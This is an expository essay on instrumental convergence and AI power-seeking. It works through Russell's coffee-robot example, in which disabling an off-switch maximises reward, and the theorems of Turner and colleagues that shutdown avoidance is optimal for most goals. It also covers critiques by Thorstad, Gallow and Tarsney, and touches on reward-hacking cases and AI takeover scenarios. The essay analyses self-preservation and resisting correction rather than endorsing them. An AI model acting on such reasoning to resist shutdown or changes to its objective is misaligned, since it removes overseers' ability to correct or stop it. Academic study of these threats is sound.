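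There are also possibilities between complete freedom and a single moral truth. Armstrong suggested to Häggström thinking of an AI's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if orthogonality is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There might instead be a limited number of resting places, some good for people and some terrible. People who think hard about how to live don't all reach the same answer, which is some evidence against a single resting place, although people are not superintelligent.

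A machine with broad abilities, then, can consider whether its final goal is worth having, and Müller and Cannon are right that this sets it apart from AlphaGo. It doesn't follow that the machine will change its goal, or that a change would be good for people. To show both, Müller and Cannon need something close to the Tall Order, and philosophers disagree about every part of it. Häggström concludes that the possibility of a change for the better lowers the risk without removing it, and adds that the remaining risk is not tiny. His estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is about 10%, but it depends on much more than orthogonality.

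## Can a system with no general intelligence have a reason to seek power?

In 2019, several researchers argued in public about a robot that fetches coffee. Yann LeCun of Facebook and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just written in their article "Don't Fear the Terminator" that intelligence by itself doesn't create a drive for domination, "any more than horns do". The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any such drive. A reader collected their comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

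Russell's argument uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model of choice that consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. In his example, the agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says that the best policy for fetching coffee must include pressing the button, and that this is a simple mathematical fact unrelated to hatred or a survival instinct.

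### Ten steps to the coffee

Russell gave no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose the delivery takes n = 10 steps and earns a reward of 1. At each step, the human switches the robot off with probability p = 0.01, in which case it gets nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so each step of delay takes 1% off the value of the reward. The robot can spend one extra step disabling the switch. The human might still switch it off during that step, but not afterwards. (Russell's button disables the human instead, which makes no difference to the arithmetic.) The two plans are worth

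$$V_{\text{leave}} = \gamma^{n}(1-p)^{n} = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

$$V_{\text{disable}} = \gamma^{n+1}(1-p) = 0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$$

Disabling the switch delays the coffee by one step but cuts the number of risky steps the robot has to survive from ten to one. This raises its expected reward by about 0.068, so a robot that maximises expected reward will disable the switch.

Comparing the two formulas shows that disabling pays exactly when

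$$\gamma > (1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.914, which is below the discount factor of 0.99, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. For a one-step task the right-hand side is 1, and no discount factor exceeds that. The robot then has no reason to touch the switch, because it could deliver the coffee in the time it takes to disable it. For a two-step task with the example's numbers, the robot does equally well either way. Russell's "however small" holds only if there is no penalty for delay. With ten steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a switch-off chance below about 0.11% per step is too small to justify the delay.

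The robot's reason depends on the length of the task, the size of the risk and how much it discounts the future, not on whether it can do many tasks, learn new ones efficiently or reflect on its goals. The robot only has to compare two numbers, which a pocket calculator can do. A system with no general intelligence in any of these senses can therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It does need a model that includes the human and the switch. Russell put both in the robot's model, but whether a real coffee machine would represent its own off-switch is a separate question.

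### Brakes and safeguards

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He would add safeguard terms to the objective and compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes.

The coffee MDP supports his claim. If disabling the switch brings an immediate penalty of more than about 0.068, the robot does better by leaving it alone. But the penalty needed depends on the task. For a delivery that takes 100 steps, with everything else the same, it would have to exceed about 0.22. A penalty for disabling the switch also doesn't discourage the robot from locking the human out of the kitchen. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

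LeCun also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to stay on disappears. That is true in the model, since there is no more reward to lose, and it is a good argument for giving machines tasks that end. He also wanted designers to be able to add new terms to the objective when an unforeseen problem comes up, but in the model the robot may have a reason to resist this. Suppose the human might change its objective from coffee to tea instead of switching it off. If the robot scores the future by its present goal, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does, then a 1% chance per step of this change lowers its expected score by exactly as much as a 1% chance of shutdown, so it has the same reason to prevent either.

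Russell's best evidence that people do choose bad objectives came from LeCun, who had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. He described the platform as "not super-smart" but extremely powerful, because it connects with billions of people for hours every day. The example shows that a system can have a great deal of influence even if its abilities are fairly narrow. It doesn't show a machine protecting itself, and Facebook was able to change the objective.

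Zador questioned whether attacking the human would be optimal, since people might retaliate. If we add this risk to the model, the robot should leave the switch alone when disabling it carries more than about a 7.7% chance that somebody destroys the robot in response. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have many other options, such as putting a force field around its off-switch. Russell answered that he wants to avoid this too, which seems right, because a robot that nobody can switch off is a problem even if it never hurts anyone.

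Zador compared Russell's claim that pressing the button was mathematically optimal to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a solution but not a very natural one. Russell had shown that some objectives give a simple agent a reason to resist shutdown, and LeCun had shown that others don't. A single example could no longer settle the argument, because they needed to know how common each kind of objective is.

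### Counting goals

Suppose an agent can reach N + 1 end states and will stay forever in whichever one it chooses. One of them is being switched off. We don't know what the agent's goal is, so we give each end state a random reward, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Being switched off is the best outcome with probability 1/(N + 1), and avoiding it is optimal with probability

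$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

If a robot has one alternative to shutdown, half of its possible goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown. If it has 99 alternatives, 99% of them do. These shares equal the chance that a particular robot has such a reason only if we can do no better than treat its goal as a random draw.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into general theorems. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do:

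$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here s is the agent's present state, D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and R is a reward function drawn from D. V* is the highest total discounted reward any policy could collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already in s and its choices can't affect that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into something like an average per step, which keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

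Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets whatever reward the off state has, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

The theorems compare situations by the futures they leave open. Let F(s) be the set of futures the agent can bring about from state s, where a future records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The illustration is a small maze with two rooms. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in one particular corner or go back and forth between two corners. In the right-hand room, it can do the equivalent of either or stay in the other corner, so the right-hand set of futures contains a copy of the left-hand one.

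One theorem is that states with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \text{POWER}_{D}(s',\gamma)$$

The other is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose actions a and a′ lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the futures available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. Then

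$$P_{D}(s,a,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; P_{D}(s,a',\gamma)$$

where P is the probability that an action is optimal for a reward function from D.

Turner and colleagues explain the subscript "most" as a vote. They start with any distribution over reward functions and reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way. Each reassignment counts as a vote for whichever side of the inequality it makes larger, and the side with more options never loses. For instance, a goal that gives reward only for sitting in a left-hand corner counts as a vote for the left-hand room, but swapping the labels produces an equally simple goal that counts as a vote for the right-hand room. The inequality holds even if the winning margin is narrow or the vote is tied, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech.

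The result about shutdown applies to agents that care only about their average reward in the long run (γ = 1). Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state that they would then stay in forever. Shutdown is one such state, so they tend to avoid it altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, if a ghost is about to kill the player on the left and thousands of possible futures lie in other directions, not going left is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. An agent with γ = 0, by contrast, considers only the reward of the next state. If the rewards are random, it is equally likely to enter a room with many exits and a room with one. The coffee robot's one-step task was similar, because in both cases the agent gains nothing by keeping options open for later.

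Because power is an average over goals, more of it isn't always better for a particular goal, even for a patient agent. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one road leads to three destinations and another leads to only two of them, but more directly. The road to all three offers more power (3/4 versus 2/3 if the rewards are random). But two times out of three, the shorter road also reaches the destination with the highest reward, and then the agent should take the shorter road.

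### What the theorems assume

The theorems place no conditions on how many kinds of task the agent can do or how quickly it learns, but they do rest on strong assumptions about the environment and the agent. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent follows a policy that is optimal for its reward function. The environment must also have symmetries that make one set of options a relabelled part of another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They add that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

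"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". How reasonable this is depends a great deal on the environment. The paper's illustrative maze has eight states, and a short program could find the optimal policy for any reward function on it. An optimal policy for the physical world would take far more intelligence than any human has. The theorems cover both cases as long as the environment meets their conditions, so they don't require general intelligence, but anyone who applies them to a machine acting in the world is assuming that it is very capable.

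The symmetry condition also leaves many choices undecided, because the theorems don't rank two sets of options when neither contains a copy of the other. The problem extends beyond one definition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds something importantly right in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. It also argues that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense, because he meant it to hold for a wide range of goals and environments.

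### Agents that choose badly

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that one of these assumptions, that the agent is optimal, is unnecessary. The agent's way of making decisions only has to be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Their simplest example is a Pac-Man player with three possible fates: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Suppose that these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign the numbers, and several kinds of player do the following:

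| How the player chooses | What happens over the six assignments |
|---|---|
| Takes the outcome with the highest value | Survives in four |
| Takes the outcome with the lowest value | Survives in four |
| Usually takes the highest, with occasional mistakes | Survives with a probability of at least 99% in four and under 1% in two |
| Takes any outcome worth at least 3, at random | Certain to survive in two, and has an even chance in four |
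| Ignores the values and picks at random | Survives with probability 2/3 in all six |
| Always goes to the ghost | Dies in all six |

In the general version, a decision procedure takes a setting θ, such as a utility function, and chooses an outcome from set A or set B with some probability. Suppose that whenever a setting makes A more likely, we can rearrange it in n ways that each make B more likely, without ever producing the same setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1, so at least n/(n + 1) of all the rearrangements make B at least as likely as A. For the Pac-Man player who takes the highest value, n is 2, which gives the same two thirds as the counting example with N = 2. The player who always goes to the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing the values never changes his choice.

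In Turner and Tadepalli's account, even an agent that chooses at random, or one that seeks out the worst outcome, can "tend to seek power". Such an agent needs no wisdom about what to aim for, but they assume it is competent at reaching whatever outcome it pursues. In a footnote, they explain that their random agent picks a random final outcome and then acts to reach it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that turns the wheel at random isn't likely to reach most destinations. This competence is easy to overlook in the Pac-Man example because the player can bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty.

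The counting argument also depends on the settings being about outcomes. Suppose the player has five moves, four of which will kill him. If he values the moves themselves rather than their consequences, then by the same counting argument, four fifths of the assignments make him choose a move that kills him. A system that only has preferences about which button to press next has no general tendency to stay in operation, however retargetable it is.

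### Where breadth comes in

To see what competence adds, Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for machines because the player has to do a lot before earning any points. They imagine training an agent on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's behaviour in response to rewards. The reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end, with a different weight for each kind.

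DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No choice of reward weights will make it train an agent that leaves, because the agent never encounters the rewards outside. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. If the key is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay where it is. Swapping the two reward weights makes it leave to get the sword. A still better explorer, such as the Go-Explore algorithm, can probably reach many more combinations of items, so it is even more retargetable.

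The relevant kind of generality here is breadth in the range of outcomes that the system can reach. That range may lie within a single game, and the system doesn't need to reflect on whether swords are worth having. The breadth also belongs to the training algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli point out that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the agent it produces. A flexible training process could produce an agent that plays only Montezuma's Revenge. But the result would apply to power over people only if training could produce agents that can act effectively in the world, including against their designers' wishes. They say that the agents of 2022 weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions.

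They also speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them to more kinds of outcome. If so, making algorithms more useful would also make them somewhat more likely to seek power. This is plausible, since a household robot is more useful if its owner can tell it to do the laundry as well as the dishes. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the range of outcomes has to be before power-seeking becomes a concern.

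Turner and colleagues had already described how an agent's knowledge affects its power. One of their examples has five possible end states, two of which are almost impossible to find because each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy end states, and would be 5/6 if it could work out the whole environment, though the environment itself stays the same. Until it knows about the hidden states, the agent does better to go where two of the easy states are, even though a perfect agent would have the most power elsewhere. So a limited system can have a reason to seek the power it knows how to use, which may be very little.

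### Is this the kind of power people worry about?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these theorems support the case for catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case needs a claim about agents pursuing enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues mainly prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown and keep options open. An agent that wants to save the whales would want to be in a good position to do so, and that would count as seeking power in their sense. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad notes that they offer no extended argument for this.

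An earlier model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, deals somewhat more directly with resources and doesn't count goals. It divides the universe into regions and assumes that the agent cares about the final state of some of them and is indifferent to others. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that uses only spare resources, gives them all back and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually return the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to never leaves the agent worse off. The agent's indifference to people living in that region therefore doesn't protect them.

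This argument about resources applies to any agent that fits the model, whatever its other goals. It shows that extra resources never leave the agent worse off, but not that they make it better off. They help only if the agent's best plan has a use for them, and a coffee robot with a full tank may have none. Zador's point about retaliation also applies, since an agent could lose resources by trying to take them from people who fight back. The model assumes that the agent finds the best plan across the whole universe, so it gives a narrow system a reason to take resources only in the small universe that the system can plan for.

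### Counting sheep

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless happening inside the machine, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and by the theorem most reward functions will favour going there.

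In the N/(N + 1) example, with 99 alternatives to shutdown, only 1% of goals favour shutting down. If we replace the off state with 9,900 separate sheep-counting states, about 99% of goals favour Dreamland. For everyone outside, nothing has changed, because the machine is still out of action.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, we can easily remove the danger by building one. If they would see that all of its states are much the same and treat it like an off-switch, then counting states is a poor way to predict what they would do.

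Defenders should accept that an intelligent agent wouldn't choose Dreamland just because it has many states, since most goals that anyone would give a machine don't distinguish one imaginary sheep from another. They can then count the features that a goal might depend on instead of counting states. Turner and Tadepalli already do this for Montezuma's Revenge, where they shuffle the weights on different kinds of item. Suppose the agent can have only one of five features, and only one of the five is available in Dreamland. If we shuffle the weights, Dreamland is best one time in five, however many states it has.

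This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theorem less neutral than it appeared, because somebody has to decide what counts as a feature. If each breed of sheep is a separate feature, more goals favour Dreamland again. The proportion of goals that favour staying on therefore depends on how we describe the possibilities, much as Deep Blue's rank on Legg and Hutter's scale depended on how they weighted the games.

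Adding Dreamland to the MDP doesn't affect the coffee robot, however, because there is no coffee in Dreamland. The robot still compares 0.886 with 0.818. Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, but Russell needed only one such goal, and fetching coffee is one that somebody might actually choose.

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

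Thorstad's remaining objection is that a permuted reward function doesn't influence anyone. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. The agent acts on those values, even though most ways of shuffling them would make it prefer something else. The shuffled values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them, for example through slightly different training.

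He doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a different upbringing could easily have swapped the two numbers. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her increases the number of permutations in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to become one. An advanced AI with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data might likewise be unlikely to prefer human disempowerment to its own shutdown.

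Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that their voting analogy treats all permutations equally, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. That is true of a coffee objective with no safeguards, but the theorem can't show how hard it is in general, because it doesn't model designers or training.

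In the best reply, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received during training. They assume the agent is equally likely to learn any of these goals. They show that one can redirect the agent away from shutdown in a new situation without changing the rewards it received in training, and conclude that it is likely to avoid shutdown there.

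This works fairly well for the old lady example. Thorstad's upbringing presumably taught him about robbery, so it ruled out values that favour it. But training constrains goals far less in situations it never covered. If a robot has never faced a real chance of someone switching it off, goals that treat shutdown very differently may all fit its training equally well. In that case, the permutations describe goals the robot might actually have learned.

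The argument's weak point is its assumption that all of these goals are equally likely. People generalise from what they have learned, so someone whose parents never mentioned blackmail will usually work out that it is wrong. Thorstad expects capable systems with broad training to generalise similarly. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer to one question is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, but it gives some reason to think that some goals compatible with training are more likely than others.

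In this argument, general intelligence is a reason for reassurance. Thorstad's hope depends on a machine understanding people well enough to learn what they care about and apply it to new cases. The only thing the coffee robot understands about people is that one of them might switch it off. It can't learn that disabling the switch is wrong unless someone gives it a penalty for doing so, and as LeCun said of brakes, someone would have to remember to include that penalty.

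## When does a reason to seek power predict that a system will seek it?

The coffee robot has only one goal, so it will disable its switch whenever doing so raises its expected reward. Most people have several goals and values to weigh. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

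Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help many agents to the prediction that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad separates the two and adds a third claim, which he thinks the case for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: several things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several things of this kind.
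- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Nearly everyone wants some money, far fewer would seriously harm others to get a lot of it, and hardly anyone tries to control all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

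### The price of power

Suppose an agent can either carry on as before or try to gain power. It values carrying on at s, success at w and failure at f, where f is the lowest of the three, and its chance of success is p. Trying has the higher expected value when

$$p > \frac{s - f}{w - f}$$

If s is 0.5, w is 1 and f is 0, the agent should try when its chance of success is above 50%. If it is already doing fairly well, with s at 0.9, that chance must be above 90%.

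The value w has to include anything the agent dislikes about how it got the power. With the stolen money, Thorstad would be richer, but he would also be a bank robber, and he prefers his present life to that. His w is therefore below his s, so the right-hand side is greater than 1 and no chance of success is high enough to justify the robbery. Goal Realization leaves this out, since it is only the claim that power would be useful to have.

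The philosopher Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take and might fail anyway. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the way to the shop.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that these costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this is an assumption about the agent's desires, and people who accept orthogonality should be wary of making it. He is right about s, w and f, but not about p, because an agent that is better at getting what it tries for has a higher chance of success whatever it wants. It will often need less time, too. Greater ability therefore makes an attempt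 more attractive to any agent whose w is above its s, but not to someone like Thorstad, who wouldn't rob the bank even if he were certain to succeed.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step. It argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and it doubts that the existing accounts can support a dangerous kind of convergence. On one natural account, a means promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. A lottery ticket makes it more likely that its owner will one day buy a yacht, but we can't predict from this that people who want yachts will buy lottery tickets.

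### How misaligned would a system have to be?

One common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will soon deploy many misaligned systems, whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and that these systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. For example, a system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but is no cause for fear.

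He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, so the deterrent that keeps Thorstad out of the bank is missing or too weak. In rapid swamping, the agent may weigh that harm properly, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm.

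Thorstad accepts that training can give a system goals its designers did not intend. Designers often reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An agent may also learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad also accepts that bad goals may be hard to detect, since a system with the goal of disempowering people would have good reason to hide it.

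He denies that any of this amounts to severe misalignment. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks no known case of a goal generalising badly comes close to what the argument requires. He says any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests.

But a system can explain a mistake without caring about it, as a paperclip maximiser could if it understood why its designers didn't want the Earth turned into paperclips. Thorstad's argument is stronger as a claim about training. If a system already understands what people mean, it should be easier to train it to do what they mean. That is plausible, but whether the system does what they mean still depends on how it is trained.

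Thorstad's third claim is also stronger than the premise he takes from Carlsmith, which is that some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. Thorstad asks for a wide range of agents, but one sufficiently capable agent might be enough. Still, instrumental convergence was supposed to explain why we should expect power-seeking, not just why it could happen if we were unlucky, so it is reasonable to ask about a wide range of agents.

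### What would random desires favour?

If we know nothing about an agent's desires, we can treat them as random and work out which choices they would favour. Gallow does this for an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He assigns a random number to how much Sia would like each way the world could turn out. These numbers are independent, have the same mean, and are distributed symmetrically around it. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Gallow uses a weak standard for convergence, counting an action as convergent if Sia is more than 1/n likely to choose it from n options.

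In a single choice between two actions, Sia has no bias, because random desires are equally likely to favour either action, whatever the actions are. With more options or further choices to come, Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values. A sure thing is therefore more likely to be the best option on the list (and also more likely to be the worst). If the random numbers follow the same bell curve for every outcome, the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to

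$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2}$$

where the term inside the sum is the probability, squared, that action A leads to outcome W. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for the toss of a fair coin. Suppose Sia can choose one certain outcome or either of two coin tosses, and all five possible results are different. She picks the certain one about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time, so the bias is real but modest.

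Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will later choose a. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. This assumes she judges the future by what she wants now, and *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

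The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others, she will take today's only if it is her favourite, which happens one time in five. This resembles the counting argument about shutdown, which compares one end state with many others. Gallow finds the bias whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides again at each step.

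He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list: survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If Sia improves her own mind, she may even leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. For survival, he imagines a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which Sia faces the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, a Sia who commits to a plan is much more likely to play roulette, because most possible plans start with a round of it.

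The roulette game shows that wanting more choices differs from wanting to survive. But it's unusual because the safe option leaves Sia with no further choices, just as dying would. Outside such games, an agent usually has more choices ahead of it if it survives.

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. A world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her, and a plan to eliminate people might leave a lot to chance because their response would be unpredictable. He also points out that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

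However, the absence of a bias isn't very reassuring. Gallow also proves that if Sia can care about her actions as well as their results, then she will choose each of n options with a probability of at least (1/2)^(n − 1). If she had three options and one was to wipe out humanity, random desires would lead her to choose it at least a quarter of the time. With thirty options, this minimum would be about one in five hundred million. So we can't estimate the risk from these results without knowing which options a real system would have.

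Real goals are also unlikely to look like Gallow's random ones. A machine that wants decimals of pi will value two worlds with the same number of decimals almost equally, even if a leaf falls in a different place, whereas Gallow's Sia may love one and hate the other. Gallow treats undesigned desires as a random draw because he takes the orthogonality thesis to imply that we have no reason to expect some rather than others. But Bostrom states the thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have some other desire, though he sets this worry aside.

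### Power as a range of options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney takes a more favourable view of convergence. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree in which each path ends in an outcome. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent is more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

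Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no utility function is ruled out and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He then compares four ways of making "wider range" exact:

| What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the weaker position, and more | More likely to choose the stronger position |
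| All the lotteries of the weaker position, with room to improve on them in every direction | Almost certain to choose the stronger position |
| The first kind of advantage, but only after swapping the labels on outcomes | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| The second kind of advantage, but only after swapping the labels on outcomes | More likely to choose the stronger position |

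The advantage in the second row is the most valuable because it helps with any goal. Extra money or computing power might provide it, though Tarsney admits this is an idealisation. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain such an advantage.

Free information is another example. A walker who looks at a map can still take the road she would have taken without it, so looking never reduces her options and may add to them. Tarsney argues that survival works similarly. An agent that stays alive could do nothing, and if doing nothing leads to the same results as being dead, staying alive only adds options.

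Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, mainly because he describes outcomes differently. His outcomes include what Sia did, so "alive and idle" and "dead" are different outcomes, and she may prefer either. Tarsney assumes, with what he calls a modicum of idealisation, that being idle and being dead can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney's assumption better suits a machine that cares only about how many paperclips there are, while Gallow's better suits an agent that might care about its own actions or mind being interrupted.

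Even on Tarsney's approach, we can't rank every pair of options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, prefers to rule out the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

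Neither kind of power is simply greater, and we can't predict which kind the agent will choose without knowing how easily it is satisfied. Most real choices involve such trade-offs, so Tarsney's positive results may seldom apply exactly.

### When almost every goal favours the same choice

The trade-off disappears if the agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants, and having nearly absolute power is almost as good.

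Suppose our two agents currently have no power, so that all four outcomes are equally likely. The easy-to-please agent has an expected utility of 3/4, and the hard-to-please one has 1/4. Both can bid for absolute power, where success would be worth 1 to either agent and failure would be worth 0. By the formula for p, the first should try if its chance of success is above 75%, and the second if its chance is above 25%. If the chance is 50%, we need to know which agent we have to predict whether it will try, but at 90% both will.

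This is why convergence is more predictive for agents within reach of near-absolute power. As the chance of success approaches certainty, the differences between their goals matter less, as long as they don't dislike anything about the attempt itself and aren't already almost satisfied. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything near absolute power, and seeking power is risky and means giving up the chance of a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative about AI agents in such a world.

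The agent's abilities affect this result through its chance of success and the range of outcomes it could then control, but the number of different tasks it can do is not a factor. The match-playing program has absolute power over who takes the last match because it can force either result. Tarsney's example requires even less ability. Several friends are ordering a pizza, and each will accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, although none of them is especially clever.

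The prediction therefore depends on capability, meaning control over outcomes, which an agent may have because of its position or because other people yield to it. An AI that is mediocre at a thousand tasks might have no realistic route to power, while a specialist in charge of something everyone depends on might have one. Controlling a minor outcome, such as what happens to a pizza, is still far from controlling humanity, and broad ability could be one way to gain that greater control.

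The pizza example also shows that an agent can gain power without disempowering anyone else. Tarsney expects that to change when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, because an agent can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also seek to disempower others.

Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. If we know nothing about an agent, he suggests, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so random agents might still lean towards power. But no prediction could then be certain, because a strong enough aversion outweighs any benefit. And once developers train a system to avoid seizing power, we know something about its preferences, so there is less reason to treat aversion and attraction as equally likely. He leaves exact probabilities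 to future research, but says that even odds of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

### Are the plans themselves dangerous?

Some people who expect a catastrophe think these questions about an AI's desires miss the point, because the danger is in the plans. They consider a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write, with shorter ones more likely, and kept only if it would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as fast-running copies of human brains on computers. They expect that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody chose it out of malice.

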